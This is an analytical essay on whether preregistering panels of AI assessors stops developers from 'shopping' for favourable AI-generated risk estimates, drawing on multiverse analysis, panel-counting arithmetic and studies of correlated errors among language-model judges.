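# Does fixing the aggregation rule stop assessor shopping, or move it to the choice of panel?

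## What registering a panel fixes and what it leaves open

AI developers and the bodies that oversee them use AI models to score other AI systems' outputs, rate their behaviour or estimate the probability that something will go wrong. The models' answers vary with the model and the wording of the question, and a party with a stake in the result can exploit this. In assessor shopping, the party tries several AI assessors and reports the one whose answer suits it. One remedy is for the party to commit in advance, in a dated public record, to a panel of assessors and a formula for combining their answers, and then publish only the combined answer. The dispute is over whether this ends the shopping or moves it to the earlier choice of assessors for the panel.

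Suppose a developer may release a new system only if an AI-generated estimate puts the probability of a serious security incident in the system's first year below 10%. The developer has access to eight commercial models. It can ask each model for the probability outright, ask for the probability given the safeguards described in an attached document, or tell the model to reason as an insurer would. Each wording is defensible, and they may well produce different estimates.

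An assessor is one AI model run with one prompt and fixed settings, which returns a score, a verdict or a probability. The prompt is all the instructions, questions and background material given to the model. Changing any part of it makes a new assessor, so eight models and ten wordings give eighty assessors. A panel is a set of assessors, and the aggregation rule is the formula that combines their answers into one, such as the mean, the median or a majority vote. The pool is all the assessors from which a panel could plausibly have come. Registration is a dated public record of the panel, prompts and rule, made before the reported run. The chooser is the person or body that decides which panel to register. Steering means moving the reported result in a wanted direction through choices that each look defensible.

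Reporting only the most favourable of several answers biases the result even when every assessor works properly. Suppose the answers in the pool follow a bell curve centred on 14%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, so that a typical assessor would fail the developer. One assessor drawn at random still returns a figure below 10% about 21% of the time. If the developer tries five independent assessors, the chance of getting at least one such figure is 70%, and with ten it is 91%. The lowest of ten answers averages 6.3%, and a reader who sees only that figure will take it for a typical answer. Real assessors share training data and make similar mistakes, so their answers vary less than independent draws would. The bias is therefore smaller than this arithmetic suggests, but it still favours the developer.

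Verga and colleagues proposed panels of language-model judges in 2024, before such panels were used against assessor shopping. Their aim was to grade the output of language models better and more cheaply by replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families. A panel that is supposed to prevent shopping also needs a commitment that binds whoever chooses it before the answer is known.

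### The order of events

The process has six steps, and registration bears on them unequally.

| Step | What the chooser can decide | Does registration close the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the pool | Which models, versions and wordings count as candidates | No |
| Try assessors | Which candidates to test, and on what material | No |
| Register | Which panel, prompts and rule go on record | No, but the choice is final from here on |
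| Run | Whether to swap a model, reword the question or run again | Yes, if the record also fixes the number of runs and the treatment of refusals |
| Combine | Mean, median or vote, and whether to drop an outlier | Yes |
| Publish | Whether to publish, and in how much detail | Only if the record obliges the chooser to publish |

Registering a panel therefore stops a developer from selecting one after the registered run, but not before it. The conditions in the last column also matter. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so if the record omits the number of runs, a developer can repeat the exercise until the figure falls. A developer that registers five panels and publishes only one is still shopping, for panels instead of assessors.

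Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose the assessors for a figure it published about its own work in September 2026. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal work records and placed 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It says it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

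The results of such an exercise depend heavily on wording. At AL3 the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction; at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. A prompt that defined "most of a task" loosely would move records from AL3 to AL4, and so would a model that applied the definitions more loosely. This isn't evidence that Anthropic steered the figure, and it isn't obvious which direction the company would prefer. A high share would advertise Claude's abilities and support chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier development, while a low share would reassure people who worry about loss of control. But to rule out steering, an outsider would need to know which models and prompts Anthropic considered as well as which ones it used.

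Outside assessors are not enough on their own, because the developer may still control what they publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A registered panel needs a similar right to disclose redactions. Without it, readers may receive a number that follows the rule but be unable to see what went into it.

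### Forking paths and the multiverse

Statisticians met the same difficulty in human research well before anyone used language models as judges. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguished three ways a researcher may choose when several tests are possible. The researcher may fix the test before seeing the data, run a single test whose details depend on the data, or run many tests and report the best, which is known as fishing. In the second case, other data would have led to a different test that looked just as reasonable. Gelman and Loken argued that data-dependent choice is the common case and needs no dishonesty, since each decision seems obvious once the researcher has seen the data. Their examples include two studies of women's menstrual cycles published in the same journal in 2013. In one, the researchers counted days 6 to 14 as the period of peak fertility.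 In the other, they used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and left out the remaining days. Both teams found statistically significant results with the definition they had picked.

Assessor shopping is fishing in this sense, with the assessor's configuration in place of φ. Registration is meant to replace it with a choice made before the data arrive. But if the person choosing the panel has already seen answers from the pool, the choice still depends on the data, whatever the registration date.

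Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed a procedure for this problem. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. They applied it to the second of the menstrual-cycle papers, which had reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships. For that paper's first study, they listed five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to sort women by relationship status, three rules for excluding irregular cycles and two for excluding women unsure of their dates. These make 180 combinations, or 120 after removing the inconsistent ones. The published analysis had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. In the second study, 88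 of 210 did, so the conclusion depends on which combination is chosen.

In the same paper, Steegen et al. accepted that a preregistered choice cannot depend on the data. But they pointed out that the reader still sees the result of only one combination of choices, and not whether it holds across the other reasonable ones. A panel registered in good faith has the same defect. If half the plausible panels would have put the risk above 10%, the developer passed by luck, and readers cannot tell this from the registered figure alone.

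Later authors have widened the idea from data processing to the whole analysis. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, adopt a definition that covers every data-processing and statistical pipeline an analyst considers justifiable, so it is natural to include panels of assessors. But *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that an analyst can still add or omit pathways selectively. Analysts can also include too many pathways. Linde and colleagues recount a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, which a critic faulted because many of them broke the assumptions of the statistical method. A report on all plausible panels therefore shows how much freedom the chooser has, but someone must still decide which panels are plausible.

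### Two positions

One side holds that committing in advance to a single combined answer ends shopping. The bias in the developer's example came entirely from comparing answers and keeping the lowest, and someone who commits before any answer exists has nothing to compare. A panel also makes a lucky result rarer, because the median of nine assessors falls below 10% only if at least five of them answer below 10%. With the scatter assumed earlier, this happens about 2.5% of the time for nine independent assessors drawn at random, against 21% for a single one. Registration also creates a public record. Critics can rerun the registered panel, swap one model for another, and ask why a leading model is missing or why a prompt dwells on the safeguards. When a developer shops for an assessor, nobody outside sees the discarded answers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues,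 2025), which shows how easily results can be manufactured, recommends that scientists who use language models to label texts register their configurations in advance and report every combination they tested.

The other side replies that whoever picks the models, prompts and rule keeps most of the freedom to shop, because nothing requires them to choose before seeing how the assessors answer. A clinical trial is registered before the patients' outcomes exist, but a developer can get an AI assessor's answer privately and at little cost before registering the panel. Much of Gelman and Loken's own work used public data on elections and opinion that researchers had already studied many times, and they thought preregistration "close to meaningless" for such data. A developer that has worked with the same eight models for months is in much the same position, even if it never tests them on the case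 at hand, because it will have learned which ones tend to be lenient.

A developer can also choose a favorable panel that doesn't look rigged. If a pool of seven assessors answers 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17 and 21%, the median is 12% and the developer fails. A panel of the three who answer 8, 9 and 21% has a median of 9%, so the developer passes, even though the panel includes the most pessimistic assessor in the pool. The same panel's mean is 12.7%, which would fail, so the developer registers the median as its aggregation rule and can respectably justify it as protection against outliers.

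Experiments with single assessors support this side. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and a few rephrased prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true effect existed, at least one configuration produced a statistically significant one. They add that a manipulated analysis is hard to tell from a legitimate one afterwards. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a related finding by Bertran and colleagues, who gave autonomous AI analysts a fixed dataset and hypothesis. The results shifted with the model and the persona (the character that the prompt tells the model to adopt), even among methodologically sound runs. But these results concern one model at a time. To steer a panel, a chooser must find several assessors that lean the same way, or a rule that gives less weight to those that don't, and the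 figure for single configurations does not measure how often that is possible.

The two positions assume different choosers, a difference that two definitions from Baumann and colleagues make clear. They define risk as the probability of a wrong conclusion when the configuration is drawn at random from the reasonable ones, and they call a particular wrong conclusion feasible if at least one reasonable configuration produces it. For the strongest models they tested, the risk was about 31%, far below what a deliberate search could achieve, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the risk figure counts missed effects as well as invented ones. The same distinction applies to panels. If the chooser knows nothing about the assessors' answers, the reader is exposed to risk, and registration prevents a later search. But a chooser who knows the answers well can search for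 a panel that produces any feasible conclusion, and registration then preserves the result of that search.

Both sides can therefore be partly right, and each case requires establishing how much freedom the chooser still had when registering the panel. That freedom depends as much on the pool of assessors as on what the chooser knows. Gelman and Loken conceded that having many possible analyses does little harm when real differences are large and measurements are precise. If every plausible panel puts the risk from the developer's system between 2% and 4%, the system falls below a 10% threshold whichever panel is chosen. If the plausible panels' estimates range from 7% to 16%, an informed chooser can decide the verdict before the registered run begins.

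## Listing the choices and counting the possible panels

To find out how much freedom the chooser had, a reviewer should list every decision behind the registered panel and the alternatives the chooser could have defended. The reviewer should write this list before seeing the panel's result, so that the result can't influence the list. For the security-incident estimate, the list might look like this.

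| Choice | Defensible alternatives | What the record should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Newest model, cheaper sibling, last year's version | Exact version, provider and access date |
| Prompt wording | Ask outright, describe the safeguards, reason as an insurer | Full text, including attached documents |
| Criteria | Any data breach, or only one that harms customers | Definition of a serious incident, with borderline cases |
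| Rating scale | Percentage, five-point rating, yes or no | The scale and its conversion to a probability |
| Output format | A number alone, or reasoning and then a number | The format and the program that extracts the number |
| Temperature (how much randomness enters the answers) | Zero, or the provider's default | The value |
| Repeats | One run, or the average of ten | The number of runs and how they combine |
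| Panel size | Three, five or seven | The number |
| Aggregation rule | Mean, median, majority vote | The formula |
| Weights | Equal, or higher for models with a good record | The weights and the data behind them |
| Refusals and ties | Drop, rerun, or count as 50% | A rule for each, and a minimum number of valid answers |
| Retired model | Its successor, another model, or a smaller panel | A named reserve |

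The criteria, scale and output format are usually instructions in the prompt. They have their own rows because a chooser can change one without changing the rest, but a count of prompts already includes them.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify the same assessor over time. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), model versions, providers' implementations and default settings can all change while a workflow looks the same. Providers also retire models. If a model on the panel is retired between registration and the run, a developer who is allowed to pick the replacement gets a second chance to choose the panel.

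Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2026), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, suggest finding a backup beforehand among open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. They use a regression to test whether the backup performs as well as the original. In the nine text-classification tasks they tried, wherever a closed model did best, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in performance. But the test could miss a modest difference on samples of 100 to 200 documents, the size they consider typical. Two equally accurate models can also err in opposite directions, so a backup for a risk panel should be checked for the direction of its errors as well as its accuracy.

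Discarding a model's refusals can bias the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, repeated a study of German politicians' language with four language models that they ran on their own machines. One of them, Teuken, gave no usable answer for more than half of the texts. Failures were unevenly spread across the parties, so dropping the failed texts changed the mix of politicians in the sample. In the developer's case, if a model refused mainly when a scenario described a serious attack, discarding its refusals would lower the estimated risk.

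Even a careful list will miss some choices. Balaji and colleagues recount that Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from the work of AI analysts into categories fixed in advance, and about a third fitted none of them. They use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in the code but not in the written account. For example, a panel's code might read an answer of "8 to 12%" as 8%, and the registration would not show this, so the reviewer needs the code as well as the record.

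### Counting the panels

Suppose the list leaves 12 models, 8 prompts and 3 rules (the mean, the median and a majority vote), with everything else fixed. Two wordings, two definitions of a serious incident and two rating scales are enough to give 8 prompts. Each model can run with each prompt, which gives 12 × 8 = 96 single assessors. The rules don't affect this count, because a single answer needs no combining.

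If the chooser registers five different models that share one prompt, there are 12 options for the first model, 11 for the second and so on down to 8 for the fifth, which makes 95,040 ordered selections. The order doesn't affect the combined answer, and any five models can be arranged in 120 orders, so there are 95,040 ÷ 120 = 792 distinct sets. For each set the chooser picks one of eight prompts and one of three rules, which gives 792 × 8 × 3 = 19,008 possible panels.

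If the prompt can be chosen separately for each of the five members, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign the eight prompts. The total rises to 792 × 32,768 × 3 = 77,856,768.

Panels with mixed prompts are plausible. CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges*, the documentation for a software package, describes panels in which the judges use different scoring templates or one model serves several times with different prompts. If the chooser may repeat a model this way, any five of the 96 assessors can form a panel.

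| What the chooser may register | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 12 × 8 | 96 |
| Five models with a shared prompt | 792 × 8 × 3 | 19,008 |
| Three, five or seven models with a shared prompt | (220 + 792 + 792) × 8 × 3 | 43,296 |
| Five models, each with its own prompt | 792 × 8⁵ × 3 | 77,856,768 |
| Any five of the 96 assessors | 61,124,064 × 3 | 183,372,192 |

The choice of aggregation rule multiplies the count by only three, but it is the easiest choice to shop for. The CVS Health software returns the mean, median, minimum and maximum of the same scores, so a developer who runs one trial sees the result under all four rules.

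Multiplying the numbers of options gives the right total only if every option for one choice can be combined with every option for the others. Linde and colleagues had 28 conventional classifiers, which they could train on either of two mixes of data, and 24 combinations of language model and prompt, which needed no training data. They could use all of these with two kinds of verbal cue, three ways of sampling the texts and two statistical tests. The total is therefore (28 × 2 + 24) × 2 × 3 × 2 = 960. Applying the training-data choice to the language models as well would have given 1,248, including 288 duplicates.

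### Why the totals exaggerate

The panels are much less varied than a figure of 78 million suggests, so that figure does not show that the chooser could have obtained almost any answer. Twelve models give 792 possible sets of five, and each model belongs to 330 of them. If a developer registers one set, only 21 of the other 791 share no model with it. No three sets can be entirely separate, because they would need 15 models.

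Many different panels also return the same answer. If the 12 models' answers to one prompt are ranked from lowest to highest, the median of any five has at least two answers below it and two above, so it must be one of the eight answers from the third-lowest to the tenth-lowest. The 792 sets therefore produce at most eight different medians per prompt, or 64 across all eight prompts. The mean can take many more values, but replacing one of five members moves it by only a fifth of the difference between the two models' answers.

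For a pass-or-fail decision, one of the three rules is redundant. If a majority vote counts how many of the five numerical answers fall below 10%, it passes the developer exactly when the median falls below 10%. That leaves 12,672 shared-prompt panels that could give different verdicts. The remaining choice can still be harmful, because the developer needs only one panel whose result falls below 10%. How far the result can move depends on the answers.

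Nobody would seriously register some of the other panels. Suppose four of the 12 models are superseded versions that no competent assessor would still use. Excluding them cuts the number of five-model sets from 792 to 56 and the number of panels with a shared prompt from 19,008 to 1,344, so a single judgement about four models removes 93% of these panels. If those four models are the most pessimistic, excluding them may also remove most of the panels that would have failed the developer.

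### Deciding which alternatives are equally defensible

Steegen et al. built their multiverse from choices they considered reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that they offered very little guidance on when one choice is as reasonable as another. Their own framework asks what an analyst knows about the alternatives before seeing the results:

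- In a Type E decision, there is good reason to think that the alternatives measure the same thing about equally well. The choice between them is arbitrary, and all of them belong in the multiverse. Two prompts that differ only in the order of their sentences would usually qualify.
- In a Type N decision, the alternatives are known to differ, often because one is better. The analyst should drop an inferior option, such as a model that cannot follow the scoring instructions. If the options answer different questions, they belong in separate analyses. A prompt that tells the model to assume the safeguards work asks something different from one that leaves this open.
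- In a Type U decision, the analyst cannot tell whether the alternatives are equivalent, or suspects that they aren't but cannot say which is better. The analyst should explore them separately and not pool the results.

Their case for trimming is partly arithmetic. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better for each choice, only one combination (3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the share is 0.4%. An average over all the combinations then mostly reflects bad analyses.

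They illustrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They ran every combination of choices they could generate, which gave 1,216 analyses with a median effect of 0.01, close to zero. After assessing each choice, they kept two sets of six analyses, which differed in how they treated fatigue. The effects ran from 0.14 to 0.16 in one set and from −0.04 to 0.01 in the other. They knew the first set was correct because they had written the simulation. A reviewer of a risk panel wouldn't know which set was correct and would have to report both.

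Either side in a dispute over a panel could exploit a badly drawn list of choices. A critic could add weak models until a sound panel looked arbitrary. A developer could add forty paraphrases of one lenient prompt to make a low risk estimate look stable. Linde and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which an analyst with a billion observations leaves out one near the average, then repeats this a million times, leaving out a different one each time. The million results agree almost perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence of robustness.

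Trimming could let the analyst keep the convenient alternatives. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that analysts have to justify in detail, with evidence or theory, how they classify each choice. This constrains analysts where good evidence exists, but Linde and colleagues found that for language models it often doesn't. The original study of German politicians had used only DeepSeek-V3, the model with the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). By that standard, Linde and colleagues should have discarded every weaker method. They kept several because the F1 score doesn't show whether errors fall evenly across the parties and because other published studies had used such methods. They concede that others could object to this decision.

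A developer's risk estimate is even harder to check, because it concerns incidents that haven't happened. A good benchmark score is therefore a weak reason to leave other competent models out of the pool. Linde and colleagues recommend that analysts register their selection before running any analysis, and ideally have independent experts check it first. This seems the minimum for choosing a panel too.

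The simulation also suggests a test for individual exclusions. Del Giudice and Gangestad suspected that one of their four blood markers was a poor measure of inflammation. They checked it against the other markers and a related genetic measure, and deliberately did not look at its relationship with depression, the outcome of interest. Models on a panel can be tested in the same way, by checking whether each one answers the question, keeps to the format and gives consistent replies, without considering whether its risk estimates are high or low.

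### Excluding a model under criteria set beforehand

In *Who Judges Matters*, for example, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models that compare pairs of answers favour answers from their own model family, such as Llama or Qwen. They piloted a fifth family, Falcon, alongside the four they eventually used. Falcon 40B declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgements, while the other families averaged 3.4%. Its own answers also did very badly, with an average support of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.56 to 0.65 for the rest. They left Falcon out of their headline result under two criteria they had set before calculating any family preference, and kept the five-family results as sensitivity rows in their specification curve.

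These criteria concern whether Falcon works as a judge, and excluding it probably didn't help the authors' case. A judge that calls almost every comparison a tie gives its own family's poor answers about half the credit, while other judges give them almost none. This could look like strong favouritism in the data, so keeping Falcon might well have inflated the effect the authors were looking for.

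The procedure could still be tighter. Awuni and colleagues give Falcon's figures but no numerical cut-off for either criterion, and they could have seen the tie rate before setting the criteria, even if they had not yet calculated the preference score. For human annotators, their plan did include a minimum level of agreement with the others, and they excluded one of the three. Any sensible cut-off would exclude a model with 88.5% ties, but whether to exclude one with 15% is debatable. Their table of robustness checks also has no row for the five-family panel. A developer could do better by registering a rule that drops any assessor that fails to return a usable number on more than, say, 10% of trial questions, and by publishing the combined estimate with and without the dropped assessor.

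### How precisely people register their choices

Experience with human research suggests many registrations would leave much of this inventory open. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 105 study plans from OSF, a public registry that many psychologists use. Fifty-three plans used a form with little guidance, and 52 used a detailed one with 26 questions and a check for completeness. They scored each plan on 29 choices that researchers can exploit. For each choice, a plan scored 0 if it didn't restrict the choice, 1 if it restricted it partly, 2 if it left only one interpretation, and 3 if it also explicitly ruled out any departure.

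The median plan averaged 0.57 on the loose form and 0.81 on the detailed one, and the best plan averaged 1.47. There was no rule for missing data, which corresponds closely to refusals in a panel, in 81% of the loose plans and 29% of the detailed ones. There was no rule for excluding outliers, which corresponds closely to dropping an assessor that disagrees with the others, in 85% and 58%. None of the 105 plans expressly ruled out switching to a different main outcome.

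The scoring was strict. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that a registration arguably rules out departures without saying so, but they add that researchers often switch outcomes in clinical trials despite registration. Researchers also chose their own form, so the more careful ones may have preferred the detailed version. Still, the improvement was largest where the form included a direct question. The share of plans that gave no criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as a significance threshold, fell from 85% to 2%.

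The inventory can therefore serve as a registration form as well as a checklist for reviewers. Suppose the developer records only that it will use "five leading models with a shared prompt" and take the median. Of the 19,008 panels, 6,336 fit that description, and the developer could still choose among them after seeing every answer. Naming the five models reduces the number to eight, and also printing the full prompt reduces it to one.

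## Calculating how far the choice of panel can move the result

To see how far the result can move, suppose the developer puts one prompt to its 12 models and they return these estimates of the risk, in percent:

4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 41

These figures are invented, and their mean is 17.0. Four fall below the 10% threshold and eight above it. Assume for now that the developer has seen all 12 before it registers a panel, and that the models repeat their answers exactly in the registered run.

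A developer that reports one assessor can choose a figure as low as 4% or as high as 41%. If it has to register five, the average can range from 7.8% for the lowest five to 27.2% for the highest five. The table gives the same calculation for other panel sizes.

| Panel size | Possible means | Possible medians | Panels with a mean below 10% | Panels with a median below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 41 | 4 to 41 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
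| 3 | 6.0 to 32.0 | 6 to 30 | 20 of 220 (9%) | 52 of 220 (24%) |
| 5 | 7.8 to 27.2 | 8 to 25 | 16 of 792 (2%) | 120 of 792 (15%) |
| 7 | 9.7 to 23.6 | 9 to 22 | 1 of 792 (0.1%) | 56 of 792 (7%) |
| 9 | 12.0 to 20.7 | 12 to 18 | 0 of 220 | 0 of 220 |

For the median of a five-member panel to fall below 10%, at least three members must come from the four models with the lowest answers. There are 4 × 28 = 112 panels with exactly three of these models and 8 with all four, for a total of 120. The mean is harder to bring below 10% because it depends on the size of every member's answer. Only 16 panels have a mean that low, and none of them includes a model that answered above 22%.

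The percentages in the last two columns are also the chances that a panel drawn by lot would pass the developer. With five members and the mean as the rule, that chance is about one in fifty, but a developer that knows the assessors' answers and chooses the panel can pass every time.

No panel of nine can produce a pass under either rule, because the developer can leave out only three models and would need to leave out more than three of those that gave high answers. This protection depends on the share of the pool that is on the panel, so a panel of nine chosen from a hundred assessors would leave the developer plenty of room.

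A compulsory member can also help. Suppose the overseer requires the panel to include the model with the best general record, and that model answered 25%. The developer's lowest possible five-member mean is then (4 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 25) ÷ 5 = 10.4%, so the developer fails. If the rule is the median, the same panel's result is 8%, so the requirement doesn't help.

Even with all 12 models on the panel, the aggregation rule affects the result. The mean is 17.0%, the median is 14.5%, and the mean without the highest and lowest answers is 15.9%. All three are well above 10%, but if the threshold were 15%, the developer would pass under the median and fail under the other two.

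### When the chooser can only guess

Most choosers won't know every answer in advance. They may have only a rough idea of which assessors lean low, and a simplified model shows what such an idea is worth:

expected shift = r × i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the assessors' answers, and r is the correlation between the chooser's predictions and the actual answers, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. The term i is the average distance of the chosen members' predicted answers from the pool mean, in standard deviations. Plant and animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a trait will change when they breed from selected parents.

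In the pool of 12, s is 10.4 points. A chooser with perfect predictions takes the lowest five, whose average is 0.88 standard deviations below the pool mean. This shifts the result by 1 × 0.88 × 10.4 = 9.2 points, from 17.0% to 7.8%. If r is 0.5 and the predictions are spread in the same pattern as the answers, the shift halves to 4.6 points and the expected result is 12.4%. The developer would need an r of about 0.76 to bring the expected mean down to 10%, although it might still reach 10% by luck with a lower r.

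For a general comparison, we assume that the answers follow a bell curve. The table shows the i of a chooser who picks the most favourable assessors, and the share of a single assessor's i that remains when the chooser must register a panel. The last column shows how much the results of randomly drawn panels vary, compared with those of a single assessor from the same pool.

| Selection | i | Share of steering left | Share of chance variation left |
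|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 1.63 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 of 12 | 1.18 | 72% | 52% |
| 5 of 12 | 0.88 | 54% | 36% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.39 | 24% | 17% |
| 1 of 100 | 2.51 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 of 100 | 2.02 | 80% | 44% |

A panel of five from 12 therefore removes almost two-thirds of the chance variation but less than half of the steering. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, but it doesn't cancel a lean that the members were chosen to share. With a pool of 100, about what 12 models with 8 prompts each would give, a panel of five removes only a fifth of the steering.

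A steered panel also stands out more than a steered single assessor does. In the invented pool, the means of randomly drawn panels of five average 17.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The lowest possible panel mean is about 2.5 standard deviations below that, while the lowest single answer is only 1.2 standard deviations below the average single answer. So a reviewer who can run the whole pool has a fair chance of noticing a heavily steered panel.

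The model rests on several assumptions:

- The answers follow a bell curve. The invented pool doesn't, because its high answers are more spread out than its low ones. A panel of five keeps 71% of a single assessor's downward reach (9.2 of 13 points) but only 43% of its upward reach (10.2 of 24).
- The relation between predictions and answers is a straight line. A chooser who can recognise only the one very pessimistic model would break this assumption.
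- The aggregation rule is the mean. The median responds to the order of the answers and can jump or stay still when the formula predicts a smooth change.
- The chooser picks purely by predicted answer. In practice the panel has to look respectable, so the chooser may have to include some unhelpful models, and i will be lower.

The formula is therefore useful for rough comparisons and for identifying what a reviewer has to find out. Experiments can measure the spread s, and r depends on what the chooser had seen before registering.

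### What correlated judges change

The usual case for a panel is that its members make different mistakes, which cancel when averaged. If they make the same mistakes, adding members achieves less. The effective number of judges expresses the loss as the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

Here k is the number of judges and the correlation is the average over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from the variance of the judges' average. If each judge's error has the same variance and each pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average is one judge's variance multiplied by (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) ÷ k. For independent judges the multiplier is 1 ÷ k, so n_eff is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1 ÷ correlation and can't exceed it.

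Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators on 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives n_eff = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges gave 1.96, and adding more judges with this correlation could not raise n_eff above about 2.6.

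All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would be right on about 94%.

Correlation between assessors' errors makes a panel's average less accurate, but it also reduces how far a chooser can shift that average. Suppose each assessor's risk estimate has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of five randomly chosen assessors has a typical error of 4.5 points. With Kohli's correlation it is 7.2 points, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the assessors share. But the shared error moves all the estimates together, so a chooser can't exploit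 it by selecting particular assessors. The spread among the assessors falls from 10 points to 7.8, and the greatest expected shift from choosing five of 12 falls from 8.8 points to 6.8.

In the extreme case, every model in the pool answers 9% when the true risk is 20%. The choice of panel then cannot change the result, and every panel wrongly passes the developer. Agreement across all plausible panels can therefore show that the chooser did not steer the result, but it does not show that the estimate is right.

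A reviewer using the shift formula shouldn't reduce s again to allow for correlation. If s comes from the answers to the question at hand, it already leaves out any error the assessors share.

Correlation also doesn't capture a constant difference between judges. If one assessor always answers five points below another, their errors are perfectly correlated and the pair counts as one independent judge, yet a developer can still gain five points by picking the lower one. A low n_eff is therefore a poor reason to assume that a panel was hard to steer. The reviewer should also compare the assessors' average answers, because a developer would look for assessors who are consistently lenient.

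### Choosing which correlations to have

Correlations in Kohli's study varied widely around the average, from 0.161 to 0.603 depending on the pair of judges. The three highest were between models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, GPT-4o and Claude 0.588, and GPT-4o and Gemini 0.52. By the formula, a panel of these three would be worth only about 1.4 independent judges, even though it would look diverse. Picking the best judge from each of the seven families gave an n_eff of 1.93, lower than that of all nine judges together.

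Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern when newer models judged which of two responses was better. On the 400 pairs used for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, which again makes three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The main panel, five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, had a lower correlation of 0.21, which makes its ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Across 68 subsets with at least five judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. For a panel of exactly five, those two values correspond to 3.3 and 2.4 independent judges.

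Given these results, a developer could cite accuracy to justify a panel of the three frontier models (the most capable ones available). They were individually right 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. The developer could instead cite independence to justify a mixed panel of 11 frontier and open-weight judges, which was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, although its majority vote was right on only 91.5% of pairs. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The developer could therefore defend whichever panel gave the lower risk estimate.

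Studies also disagree on whether models from the same company make especially similar errors. Kohli found only slightly higher correlations within companies than between them. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, report more dependence within companies. When models judged toxic content, dependence was 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 between them. But when they judged summaries, the DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on one another than models from different companies were. Requiring one model per company is still a sensible way to avoid filling a panel with near-copies, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

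Adding a different kind of model to a panel may not make its errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text. In the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Jev and the language models also gave lower ratings than human raters on six of the seven benchmarks with graded scales, so a panel drawn from both kinds would have rated lower than humans on those six too.

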